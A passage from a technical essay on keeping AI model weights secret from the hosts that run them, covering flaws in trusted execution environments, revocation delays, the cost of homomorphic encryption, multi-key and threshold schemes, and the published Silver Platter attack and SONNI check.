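The other product was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It downloaded the keys for the discs into an SGX enclave. Many of its users were unlikely to install firmware updates, and the program accepted machines even when attestation reported a known vulnerability. On one such machine, the researchers used a flaw published in 2018 to extract the attestation keys. They then wrote a program that imitated an enclave and used it to obtain the disc-player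 keys. Anyone with those keys could play or copy the films on any computer, even one without SGX.

Model weights have the disadvantages of both cases. Every site holds the same secret, as with Secret Network's master key, so one bad site can expose it. The stolen weights are also useful in themselves, like the films, and changing a key afterwards doesn't make the copy unusable.

PowerDVD also shows why an owner might hesitate to revoke. Van Schaik and colleagues write that developers can either reject vulnerable machines and lose many of their customers, or accept them and risk losing the secret. Updates come slowly. The researchers studied firmware from six manufacturers and found that half of a typical manufacturer's products had a fix 52 days after a vulnerability became public. HP took 25 days to reach that point and Lenovo took 125. A cloud company would probably install a fix faster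 than a household would, but it would still have to wait for the fix to be released.

### From release to revocation

An owner is exposed from the moment it first releases the weights to a flawed chip, even if nobody knows about the flaw yet. Someone may discover the flaw and keep quiet. Researchers may find it later, tell the manufacturer in confidence and then publish. Most owners start to withdraw their trust in the chip only after publication.

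A flaw can exist for years before it becomes public. One vulnerability in van Schaik and colleagues' survey became public in 2022 and affected all eight Intel chip families they examined, the oldest from 2015. An attacker who found it early could have used it for up to seven years, and there is no way to tell whether anyone did.

Disclosing a flaw increases the risk at first, because more people know how to carry out the attack while vulnerable machines are still trusted. ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022. Intel first planned to withdraw trusted status from the affected machines by 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. For at least 112 days, anyone could read about the attack while vulnerable machines still passed attestation.

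CyberInsider reports that the researchers behind TEE.fail told Intel, AMD and NVIDIA about the attack between April and August 2025, roughly two to seven months before publication. During that time, owners of weights had no reason to stop releasing keys unless someone also told them about the attack.

This attack may never lead to full revocation. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and that the results affect nearly all server TEEs on the market. An owner that rejected every vulnerable chip would have almost no hardware to run on. The owner can reject a signing key it knows was stolen, but a host that steals one has good reason to keep the theft secret.

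The risk of losing the weights grows with both the number of sites and the time a flaw goes undetected, because a single theft at any site is enough. As a rough calculation, suppose each site has a 0.1% chance per month that someone uses an unknown flaw to copy the weights. With *n* sites and a flaw that goes undetected for *m* months, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^(*nm*).

| Sites | 6 months undetected | 12 months | 24 months |
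|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 50 | 26% | 45% | 70% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The formula also wrongly treats the sites as equal and independent. They share the same chips and therefore the same flaws, and an attacker with a working method would go to the site with the weakest security. One careless customer could add more risk than ten well-run data centres. Still, an owner that places a model at fifty sites for two years needs far more confidence in each of them than an owner that uses one site for six months.

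### What an owner can do beforehand

Revocation can't recover copies already made, so the owner has to limit the loss before releasing the weights. The simplest way is to use fewer sites, but this makes the service slower for distant users and loses the customers who insist on having the model in their own building. Those customers' sites are among the riskiest, so refusing them would reduce the danger more than refusing the same number of typical sites.

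Controlling physical access to the server deals with TEE.fail more directly, because the attack requires handling the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a TEE is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines after WireTap and now relies on a list of trusted ones.

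This solves the problem that Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, described to Goodin: a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". It does not protect the owner against the company that runs the facility, or a government that orders the company to carry out the attack. For that, the owner would need its own guards, locks and cameras around the machines, which would mean paying for much of a private data centre inside someone else's.

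Software can make the attack harder in the meantime. The researchers propose adding a changing counter to data before the processor encrypts it, so that encrypting the same data twice gives different results. The counter takes up as much memory as the data it protects. An owner could probably do this for the keys, but hardly for a terabyte of weights.

Short-lived keys offer limited protection. An owner can design the program in the TEE to request permission every day and erase the weights if permission is denied. After a disclosure, the approved program would then stop within a day instead of running until the next restart. But a forger that had received the data key would be running its own program, which would not erase anything. Giving each site a different data key does not help much either, because all the files decrypt to the same weights. Secret sharing lets an owner replace the shares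 after a partial theft, but a TEE has no equivalent because it contains the whole model.

The owner can also release only models that it could bear to lose. A model a year behind the owner's best is worth less to a competitor, and its value keeps falling. Google's choice of Gemini 3 Flash for Dell's servers would fit such a policy, whatever Google's reasons were. The policy limits the commercial damage from a theft but not necessarily the danger from misuse, because a thief can remove an old model's safeguards and the model stays as capable as it was when it was stolen.

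Contracts can forbid the host from opening the servers, let the owner inspect them, and set damages for a leak. They probably deter large cloud companies, which have assets and a reputation to lose. But to make a claim, the owner must discover the theft and prove where it happened, which is difficult if fifty sites had identical weights and the thief runs its copy in private. Few hosts could pay damages in the billions, and a government that compels a host to copy the weights is unlikely to let the owner enforce the contract in its courts.

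## What does it cost to compute on encrypted weights?

The attacks on TEEs work because the host's machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on the weights without decrypting them, so an interposer on the memory bus or a bug in the inference software would expose only ciphertexts. The owner relies on a mathematical assumption instead of a chip maker, but the computation takes more time and memory. How much more depends heavily on whether the host multiplies encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones or by other encrypted ones.

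### Two ways to multiply

CKKS, the homomorphic scheme most used for neural networks, turns a message *m* into a pair (*a*, *b*). Anyone with the secret key *s* can recover the message, because

a·s + b ≈ m (mod q)

Here *q* is a large whole number called the modulus, and "mod q" means that the arithmetic wraps around at *q*. To encrypt, the owner picks *a* at random and sets *b* = *m* − *a·s* + *e*, where *e* is a small random error. The error makes the equation approximate, but it also protects the key. Without it, someone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could solve for *s*. Recovering *s* despite the error is a problem called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve at the sizes in use.

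In a toy example with numbers far too small for real use, the key *s* is 5, the modulus is 1,000 and the message is 40, which might be a weight. The owner draws *a* = 317 and an error of 1. Then *a·s* is 1,585, which wraps around to 585, and *b* is 40 − 585 + 1 = −544, which wraps around to 456. The host sees only 317 and 456. The owner computes 585 + 456 = 1,041, which wraps around to 41, close to the original 40.

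To multiply this weight by a visible input of 3, the host multiplies both parts by 3 and gets (951, 368). The owner can decrypt this to 123, which is the right answer of 120 plus an error three times as large as before. This is called plaintext-ciphertext multiplication, and the host needs nothing from the owner to do it.

Multiplying two ciphertexts, (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*), is harder. Multiplying out the two decryption equations gives

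(a·s + b)(a′·s + b′) = aa′·s² + (ab′ + a′b)·s + bb′

The result has three parts instead of two, and one of them is multiplied by *s*² during decryption. Left this way, the ciphertexts would grow with every multiplication. To prevent this, the owner gives the host a special key in advance, an encryption of *s*² under *s*. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that this key can be public. The host uses it to convert the *s*² part into an ordinary pair, then adds that pair to the other two parts. This conversion, called key switching, takes much more computation than the multiplication itself.

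In practice *a*, *b* and *m* are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers. The host usually multiplies them position by position. A matrix product also adds numbers in different positions, so the host has to shift all the numbers along, which is called rotation. A rotation changes the key that decrypts the ciphertext, and the host needs another key switch to change it back.

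CKKS also limits how many multiplications the host can do in a row. It stores fractions as whole numbers by multiplying them by a scaling factor, such as about a million. The product of two scaled numbers carries that factor twice, so the host divides it out once, which shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Each such division uses up one level, whether or not both numbers were encrypted. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the host has to restore a larger modulus without decrypting anything, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is more than 100 times slower than a multiplication, according to *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It also uses up a good part of the modulus it restores.

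### Why encrypting only the weights saves little

Many users already let their AI provider read their questions, so an owner who only needs to hide the weights can leave the input visible. This saves money only in the first layer, where the host multiplies encrypted weights by visible numbers. The output of that layer is encrypted, so the host must multiply ciphertext by ciphertext in every later layer.

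The owner can't avoid this by decrypting each layer's output and returning it to the host. A host that saw both the input and the output of a layer could treat each pair as a set of linear equations in the weights. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, 4,096 linearly independent inputs would be enough to solve for every weight.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 224 large weight matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers. If the input is visible, multiplying it takes little compute for only three of them, which produce the queries, keys and values of the attention mechanism in the first layer. Even this assumes that the owner reveals the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. If the table is secret, the host can look up encrypted rows in it, but then these three matrices also multiply ciphertexts.

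The usual form of private inference, with visible weights, takes much less computation. All seven matrices in a layer need only plaintext-ciphertext products. Ciphertexts are multiplied by ciphertexts in two attention products, where the model compares tokens and combines the results, and in one step that multiplies numbers position by position.

The remaining operations take about the same amount of computation in both cases, because their inputs are always ciphertexts. The host uses polynomials to approximate functions such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions. Park and colleagues use polynomials of degree 128 for one part of softmax. If the host can see these polynomials, it may learn something about the range of values in each layer, though this is a small leak compared with revealing the weights.

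So encrypting the weights adds nearly all the overhead of private inference, plus more for each weight matrix. Encrypting the input as well adds little, and an owner who already encrypts the weights might as well offer users that protection.

### How much slower are encrypted matrix products?

*Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025; final version March 2026) compares the two kinds of product directly. BLAS is a standard set of routines for matrix arithmetic that programmers have optimised for decades. Older homomorphic methods can't make much use of it because they mix the arithmetic with rotations. The paper's methods turn an encrypted product into a few ordinary ones, which BLAS can compute, with some extra processing before and after.

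They start by writing a whole encrypted matrix *M* in the same form as a single ciphertext:

S·A + B ≈ M (mod q)

*S* is a matrix built from the secret key, and the host has *A* and *B*. To multiply by a visible matrix *U*, the host computes *A·U* and *B·U*. These satisfy the same equation with *M·U* on the right, so they are an encryption of the answer. This takes two ordinary matrix products and no rotations.

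For two encrypted matrices, the host first transposes the second one, swapping its rows and columns while it stays encrypted, so that its key appears on the right: *A′·Sᵀ* + *B′* ≈ *M′*. Multiplying this by the first equation gives

S·(AA′)·Sᵀ + S·(AB′) + (BA′)·Sᵀ + BB′

This contains four ordinary products, but two of the terms now have a key on the right instead of the left. The host transposes twice more to move every key back to the left, then uses the special key to remove the square of *s*. In all, it does four products, three encrypted transposes and thousands of key switches.

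Bae and colleagues timed both methods on a single thread of an Intel server processor. The table gives the time to multiply two square matrices. Its middle column also includes their estimates of the time to convert the ciphertexts to and from the format that the faster method uses for large matrices.

| Rows and columns | Visible × encrypted | The same, with format conversion | Encrypted × encrypted |
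|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6.78 s | 6.78 s | 41.2 s |
| 8,192 | 32.4 s | 47 s | 245 s |
| 16,384 | 176 s | 239 s | 1,710 s |

Encrypting the second matrix makes the product 6 to 10 times slower without format conversion and 5 to 7 times slower with it. The transposes account for much of the difference at the smallest size, where they take 16.8 of the 41.2 seconds, but they take only about a fifth of the time at the largest.

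The comparison makes the encrypted-by-encrypted product look slightly better than it is, because its results are accurate to only 8.3 to 9.1 bits, against 13.4 to 13.7 for the other method. Park and colleagues simulated such errors in Llama 3 8B and found that 12 bits of precision did no harm, while 9 bits raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 6.13 to 6.33. The two papers measure precision differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Bae and colleagues say that other settings would improve the precision.

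A language model multiplies a large weight matrix by a narrow one with a column for each token, so square matrices are also an imperfect test. Another method in the same paper suits this shape better. It avoids the transposes by encrypting the large matrix twice, once as it is and once multiplied by the key. This preparation takes a lot of computation, but the owner can do it just once, before uploading the weights, because they don't change.

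Multiplying an encrypted matrix of 4,096 rows and columns by an input of 64 columns took 0.52 seconds when the input was visible and 1.44 seconds when it was encrypted. With 16,384 rows and columns and 128 input columns, the times were 8.19 and 19.0 seconds. The product therefore took only two to three times as long with encrypted input. The visible-input case corresponds closely to the first layer of a model with hidden weights, and the encrypted-input case to the layers after it. The times leave out format conversion, and Bae and colleagues attribute much of the time at narrow sizes to unpolished prototype code, so the ratio could change as the code improves. The method is also more precise, at about 17 bits.

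### Four times slower, or a million?

Bae and colleagues claim that encrypted multiplication of square matrices is only 4 to 12 times slower than ordinary multiplication in double precision (64-bit floating point). The more dramatic figure some readers may have heard, that homomorphic encryption is a million times slower, is also defensible, but it describes something different.

The 4 and the 12 match the number of ordinary products the two methods need. The encrypted numbers have up to 54 bits, too many for double precision to multiply exactly, so the host splits them into smaller pieces. When one matrix is visible, the host needs three products for *A* but only one for *B*, because some rounding in *B* does no harm. When both are encrypted, each of the four products becomes three. The count of 12 leaves out the transposes and the final key switches. With those included, the slowdown is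 about 22-fold at 4,096 and 16-fold at 16,384, assuming one ordinary product takes a twelfth of the time measured for all twelve.

At the other extreme, Bae and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 3.8 seconds to multiply an unencrypted 256 × 256 matrix by an encrypted 256 × 8 one. The same multiplication without encryption takes about 20 microseconds, so the encrypted version was 190,000 times slower. It also used twelve processor cores, while the unencrypted version used one thread, so it was around two million times slower per core.

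Small matrices are the worst case, because the arithmetic is trivial and rotations take nearly all the time. Xu, Kannan and Prasanna (2025) calculate in *FAME* that one step of an encrypted 64 × 64 product typically needs 127 rotations. With realistic encryption settings, a single rotation can move hundreds of megabytes to and from memory. They report that the product takes tens of seconds on an ordinary processor even with small settings, which they describe as about 1,000 times slower than unencrypted computation. That looks like an underestimate, because the product needs only 262,144 multiplications. A processor doing a billion per second would finish them in about a quarter of a millisecond, tens of thousands of times faster.

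The better algorithms have therefore removed most of the overhead from large matrix products, but a whole model would still slow down by much more than 12 times. The 12-fold figure is relative to double-precision arithmetic on one processor thread, whereas AI companies serve large models on GPUs with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which is faster by several orders of magnitude. The host also has to bootstrap, which an ordinary run doesn't require, and evaluate long polynomials in place of operations that are trivial in an ordinary run.

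### How large do the weights become?

Encryption makes the weights bigger as well as slower to use. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, and each of their coefficients takes as many bits as the modulus. The size of an encrypted model therefore depends mainly on the modulus, which depends on how many levels the owner wants.

Bae and colleagues used settings near the bottom of the range, with a 54-bit modulus and one matrix entry per coefficient, which comes to 2 × 54 bits, or 13.5 bytes, per weight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the top of the range. Its ciphertexts start with 37 levels and a modulus of about 2,240 bits, and they usually hold only one number for every two coefficients. Neither group encrypted a model's weights, so the table's figures for encrypted weights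 are calculated from these settings, not measured.

| | Unencrypted, 16 bits | Low modulus | High modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per weight | 2 bytes | 13.5 bytes | about 1,120 bytes |
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 108 GB | 9 TB |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 13.5 TB | 1,100 TB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. At the low modulus, two H100s could hold the smaller model's weights, with little room for anything else. At the high modulus, the owner would need more than 110 H100s just to store them.

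An owner would choose the low modulus. The host would compute until the data reached its last levels, multiply it by the weights there, and bootstrap afterwards. Bae and colleagues recommend this order anyway, because arithmetic takes less computation with a small modulus. The format that suits narrow inputs needs 47 bytes per weight, or 376 GB for 8 billion weights, because it encrypts everything twice with a modulus of about 94 bits. The ciphertexts of a large matrix can share their *a* parts, which could reduce the 13.5 bytes per weight towards 7.

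A host can avoid this problem with visible weights by keeping them in their compact 16-bit form and expanding each one into a polynomial shortly before use, but the expansion takes time. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system called THOR to Llama 3 8B, preparing the visible weights took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds that each layer spent on matrix products. Their own layout, which reuses the expanded weights, cut the preparation in one layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1. With encrypted weights the host would skip this step, but it would have to store the expanded form permanently and move all of it to the processor for every pass through the model.

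### Whole models so far

Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, using a single H100. The run took 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for their adaptation of THOR on the same hardware. This is the time needed to read the prompt before the model can produce its first new token. The paper, from September 2026, looks unfinished because it still has a placeholder for the perplexity of the encrypted run. In a separate test, however, all three encrypted runs produced the expected next token.

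Six minutes for 128 tokens is fast by the field's standards. Park and colleagues cite an earlier implementation that needed 295 seconds on eight H100s for the same model and number of tokens. The six-minute run is still some tens of thousands of times slower than an ordinary, unencrypted one. Running 128 tokens through 8 billion weights takes about two trillion operations, and an H100 can do nearly a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so an ordinary run should take around a hundredth of a second, allowing for inefficiency.

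However, neither the speed nor the slowdown applies to hidden weights, because the server in this system holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and state that they don't try to protect them. The user even looks up the embeddings on their own machine.

Park and colleagues also leave the weights visible. They report that Llama 2 7B takes 85 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt on eight RTX 4090 GPUs, and 33 seconds to generate each token of the answer. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take nearly three hours. They timed one layer and multiplied by 32 to get both figures. They encrypted only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, assuming that a user can put the sensitive part at the end.

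This shortcut works only if the weights are unencrypted. The host processes the first 3,968 tokens with visible weights and text, and keeps the results unencrypted for later use. If the weights were encrypted, those results would be too, and every token would take as much computation as a secret one.

In Fan and colleagues' system, products with weight matrices take roughly 5.3 of the 11.1 seconds per layer. If encrypting the weights made these products 3 to 10 times slower, as measurements by Bae and colleagues loosely suggest, Llama 3 8B would take between 12 and 32 minutes to read 128 tokens. This estimate could easily be too low, because it applies ratios measured on a processor thread to a GPU running a different algorithm and ignores the time needed to move the weights, which encryption makes larger.

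Xu and colleagues consider, among other scenarios, a company that encrypts a trained model and uploads it to a cloud, which then runs it on encrypted inputs from various customers. They observe that earlier work on special hardware for homomorphic encryption mostly assumed the model was unencrypted. Their design, for a type of reprogrammable chip called an FPGA, multiplies two encrypted matrices 221 times faster on average than existing software on ordinary processors. But the design speeds up only this operation, and the comparison is with the older, rotation-heavy methods.

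Rho and colleagues come closer to running a language model with encrypted weights, although they encrypt only a small part of the weights and the model is a tiny, two-layer version of BERT. They use LoRA, a common way to adapt a model without changing its original weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to a weight matrix *W*, so that the layer computes *XW* + (*XA*)*B* for an input *X* (these *A* and *B* are unrelated to the parts of a ciphertext). The host multiplies the encrypted input by the visible *W*, which is a large product but takes relatively little computation because *W* is not encrypted. Only the thin matrices are encrypted, so the products that need more computation for their size are small. LoRA needed 15 ciphertexts for the weights, whereas adapting the whole model would have required 368.

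The encrypted matrices in that system protect the user, whose private data went into them, and Rho and colleagues say that their work doesn't solve the theft of model weights. But a company that has adapted an open model could use the same approach to protect its own weights. It could encrypt only the thin matrices it added, usually less than 1% of the total, because anyone can already download the original weights. This would take about as much computation as ordinary private inference. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI, which keeps its whole model secret, has no public weights to leave unencrypted.

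## Who can decrypt when the owner, the host and the user are different parties?

Homomorphic encryption hides the weights only from parties without the secret key. The host can normally multiply two ciphertexts only if the same key decrypts both. So if the owner encrypts its weights and the user encrypts a question, whoever holds that key can read any ciphertext the host passes on.

### What goes wrong with a single key

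In most private inference, the user holds the key. *EncFormer* (2026), which describes a system for running transformers on encrypted data, calls this the standard pattern. It works well when the server already knows the weights. But if an owner encrypted its weights under the user's key and uploaded them to a host, the host could send them to the user, who would decrypt them. The user might even be a company the host set up for this purpose.

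The owner can instead hold the only key, decrypt each answer and pass it on to the user. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes a version in which the user is also the host, runs the encrypted model on its own machine, sends the encrypted output to the owner and gets back the decrypted result. If the host is a separate party, the owner could ask it for the user's encrypted questions and decrypt them. This arrangement is the simplest if users accept that risk.

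Users who want to keep their questions from the owner need a system in which neither party can decrypt alone. In multi-key encryption, each party encrypts under its own key, and decrypting the result requires all of their keys. In threshold encryption, the parties jointly create one public key and each holds part of the secret key.

### Separate keys for the owner and the user

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, developed a multi-key version of CKKS. The owner encrypts a weight *w* under its key *sₒ*, and the user encrypts an input *x* under its key *sᵤ*:

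a·sₒ + b ≈ w and a′·sᵤ + b′ ≈ x (mod q)

Multiplying the two equations gives

(a·sₒ + b)(a′·sᵤ + b′) = aa′·sₒsᵤ + ab′·sₒ + a′b·sᵤ + bb′

The first term contains the product of both secret keys, which neither party can calculate alone, so each party publishes an encryption of its secret key in advance. The host combines the owner's encrypted secret key with the user's public key to make a conversion key, which it uses to fold the first term into the other three. The result has three parts: one for the owner's key, one for the user's and one that needs no key.

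Each additional key adds another part and slows the computation. Chen and colleagues timed the basic operations on one thread of a laptop processor, and included the conversion in the multiplication times.

| Keys involved | Parts per ciphertext | Multiplication | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 521 ms | 95 ms |
| 8 | 9 | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

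The first row is for a single-key scheme, which Chen and colleagues include only as a rough reference. A host with thousands of customers would normally stay in the second row, because only the keys used in a particular calculation count. The stored weights don't grow with the number of customers either, since they involve only the owner's key until the host multiplies them by an input.

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and about 55,000 weights. The encrypted image took up 1.75 MB and the encrypted model 18.5 MB. The host needed 1.8 seconds per image. The network was 98.4% accurate, the same as without encryption.

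Llama 3 8B has about 150,000 times as many weights as the digit network, and it needs bootstrapping, which the digit network was shallow enough to avoid. More recent multi-key work doesn't necessarily bring the method closer to running a language model. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025), for example, describes a scheme for training a model jointly without pooling the data, not for running one.

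### One public key and a divided secret key

Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, describe a threshold scheme. The parties first agree on a random polynomial *a*. Each party *i* then picks a secret *sᵢ* and publishes

bᵢ = −a·sᵢ + eᵢ

where *eᵢ* is a small random error. Adding up all the *bᵢ* gives −*a*·(*s₁* + *s₂* + …) plus a small error. Together with *a*, this is an ordinary public key. The matching secret key is the sum of all the *sᵢ*, which no one ever assembles. Two more rounds of messages produce the special key that the host needs for multiplying ciphertexts.

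The host can then compute as if there were only one key. Ciphertexts keep their usual two parts, and a multiplication takes the same time however many parties there are.

| | Multi-key | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Each party makes its keys alone | The parties make the keys together |
| Size of a ciphertext | Grows with the number of keys | Constant |
| Time to multiply | Grows at most with the square of the number of keys | Constant |
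| A new user arrives | The encrypted weights stay as they are | The owner needs a new joint key and a new encrypted copy of the weights |
| A key holder is offline when the result is ready | No answer | No answer, unless a smaller group can decrypt |

The two schemes involve similar amounts of data per party during setup. With the same polynomial size and modulus, Chen and colleagues' scheme has 28 MB of key material per party, and Mouchet and colleagues measured 25 MB of traffic per party. Neither figure includes the keys for rotations.

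Mouchet and colleagues recommend the threshold approach when the parties are known in advance. A public AI service doesn't know its users in advance, and giving each of them a joint key with the owner would be impractical for a large model because the host would have to store a separate encrypted copy of the weights for every user. At the low modulus, each copy of a trillion weights would take up 13.5 TB.

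The owner could avoid this by splitting one permanent key with an independent organisation. Users would encrypt their questions under the joint public key, and the two key holders would re-encrypt each answer under the user's own key. The host would need only one copy of the weights, which would stay secret as long as the owner protected its part of the key. But users would have to trust the other organisation not to help the owner read their questions.

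In Mouchet and colleagues' scheme, every key holder has to take part in decryption. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2022) extends the scheme so that any group of key holders of a chosen size can decrypt. This doesn't help an owner and a single user, because lowering the requirement to one key holder would let the user decrypt the weights alone.

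The owner could divide its own key among three of its data centres and require any two to take part in decryption. The service would then survive an outage at one centre, and an intruder would have to break into two. The user could still have a separate key, because a threshold group can act as one party in a multi-key scheme. Mouchet and colleagues suggest a similar combination for a group that trains a model together and then offers it to outside users.

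### One question from start to finish

Suppose an owner encrypts the weights once with multi-key encryption and uploads them to the host along with its public keys. The user encrypts a question under its own key and sends it to the host with the user's public keys. The host runs the model and gets an encrypted answer in three parts. It sends all three parts to the user, and also sends the owner the part that needs the owner's key.

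As in the earlier toy example, the modulus is 1,000 and the owner's key is 5. The user's key is 7, and the correct answer is 120. The host's result might be 86, with 311 as the owner's part and 640 as the user's.

The owner multiplies 311 by 5 and gets 1,555, which wraps around to 555. This is called a partial decryption. The owner adds a little random noise, say 3, and sends 558 to the user. The user multiplies 640 by 7, which wraps around to 480, then adds 86 + 558 + 480 to get 1,124, which wraps around to 124, close to 120. The owner never learns the answer, because it doesn't have the user's key.

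Without the noise, the user would learn the owner's key. The user has the whole ciphertext, so it knows that the owner multiplied 311 by something and got 555, and the only number below 1,000 that fits is 5. With the noise, the same calculation gives 378, which is useless. (A user could try every small amount of noise in this toy example, but not with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients.)

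A small amount of noise protects the key, but the owner also has to hide the error already in the ciphertext. That error depends on intermediate values in the computation, and so indirectly on the weights. Mouchet and colleagues say it is an open question how much this error reveals. To be safe, they mask it with noise whose standard deviation is 2⁶⁴ times as large, for a typical security level. This uses 64 bits of the modulus, more than the 54-bit modulus that Bae and colleagues used for their fast matrix products. The host therefore has to return the answer at a larger modulus, which may require an extra bootstrapping.

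### The owner has to help with every answer

The owner does little computation for each answer, but it or a delegate must always be online. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. In the simplest design, the owner and user jointly decrypt the scores for all possible next tokens, and the user picks one and sends it back to the host encrypted. A 300-token answer then takes 300 joint decryptions. The user also sees the full list of scores each time, which is more useful for distilling the model than the chosen tokens alone.

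The host can avoid most of these decryptions by choosing the token under encryption. Earlier methods compare tokens in pairs, often as in a knockout tournament, which takes about 17 rounds for a vocabulary of 150,000. Avitan and colleagues propose CutMax, which makes no comparisons. It rescales the tokens' scores so that those below average fall below 1, then raises them all to a high odd power, which shrinks the low scores and magnifies the high ones. After three or four repetitions, only the highest score is much above zero. They report that CutMax is 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods.

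With encrypted token selection, the owner needs to help decrypt only once, at the end of the answer. But the host can't see when the model has finished, so it has to generate a fixed number of tokens or occasionally ask for a decryption. The user also can't read the answer as it is generated, and CutMax would run more slowly with two keys than with one.

An owner that stays online to help decrypt answers keeps control over how the model is used. The host can't read any answer from the encrypted weights without the owner's help, whereas a host that has copied weights from a TEE can use them forever. If the owner becomes suspicious, it can stop helping, and the host can't use the encrypted weights without the key. The owner can also limit how many answers each user gets.

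The owner's key is harder to protect when the owner needs it all day, because it can't stay offline most of the time. An intruder who steals both the key and the encrypted weights has the whole model. Giving the key to a delegate reduces the owner's work, but the delegate and the host could then decrypt the weights together.

### How a host can pass off the weights as an answer

Chen and colleagues claim that a host colluding with the user learns nothing about the weights, but they assume that the host is semi-honest. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) show what a malicious host could do.

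The host replaces the encrypted answer with a ciphertext that contains some of the weights. The owner can't tell the difference, because both look like meaningless numbers, so it provides its partial decryption as usual. The user completes the decryption and reads the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. They note that threshold encryption doesn't prevent it either, because the key holders don't check what they are decrypting.

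The attack is fast because each ciphertext holds many numbers. Chen and colleagues' whole digit network fits into fewer than twenty ciphertexts, so fewer than twenty questions would be enough to steal it. If a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B fit into about 244,000 ciphertexts. An owner that helped decrypt one ciphertext per token would reveal all the weights in about 800 answers of 300 tokens each.

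Even an honest host could reveal information about the weights through what it returns, because in the digit network the positions around the result contain partial sums. Chen and colleagues therefore have the host multiply those positions by zero before it returns the ciphertext, but a dishonest host can skip this step.

Hiding the answers from the owner makes the weights less safe because it makes the attack hard to notice. An owner that held the only key would see a list of weights where it expected scores for the next token. It could also pick the token itself and send the user only that.

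### Checking answers without reading them

Sperling and Kulkarni propose a protocol called SONNI that lets the owner test the host without seeing the user's answer. The user leaves some positions in its encrypted question empty. The owner fills them with random test numbers and shuffles all the positions. The owner then sends the host the result, the encrypted weights shuffled to match, and a random test function of the same form as the model. The host runs everything together and shouldn't be able to tell which positions are tests.

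The owner then multiplies the result by random numbers to disguise it, and provides its partial decryption. The user decrypts the disguised result and sends back a hash of the test values. The owner can work out the correct hash because it chose the test numbers and the function. If the hashes match, the owner reveals the random numbers so that the user can recover the answer. Otherwise, it stops.

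Suppose the user has *d* positions and the owner has *m* test positions. A host that puts a stolen weight in a random position avoids the tests with probability *d*/(*d* + *m*). The chance of stealing *k* weights without being caught is therefore at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. For a small model with 32,768 parameters, 1,024 positions and two tests, Sperling and Kulkarni get 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸. This number comes from the formula, not from an attempted theft. The two tests use only 0.2% of the positions.

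That tiny probability applies to stealing the whole model. With four test positions, a host that tries to steal only ten weights succeeds about 95% of the time, and one that tries to steal 128 succeeds about half the time. With two tests, the formula implies that a host could steal around 500 weights on average before it failed a check. Using half of all positions for tests reduces the chance of stealing ten weights to about 0.1%, but it also halves the number of positions available for users' data.

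The security argument depends on the host not knowing where the tests are. The user learns their positions during the check, so a colluding user could tell the host. The owner therefore has to reshuffle the positions for every question, and shuffle and encrypt the weights to match. This is feasible for 32,768 parameters but not for a model that takes up terabytes.

The shuffling also doesn't work with functions that rotate the numbers in a ciphertext, as Sperling and Kulkarni acknowledge. Chen and colleagues' network, whose protocol Sperling and Kulkarni attack, uses rotations in its convolutional and fully connected layers, so SONNI can't protect it in its current form.

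The proof also covers only a thief who replaces whole values. Because CKKS results are approximate, the owner and user round the test values before comparing hashes. A host could perhaps add a tiny fraction of a weight to each position without changing the rounded values. A colluding user could then ask the same question twice, once with the additions and once without, and subtract one answer from the other.

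A failed check doesn't show who cheated, because a dishonest user can send a false hash to get an honest host blamed. Sperling and Kulkarni expect the risk of losing the owner's business to deter hosts, but it would not deter a host acting on a government's orders.

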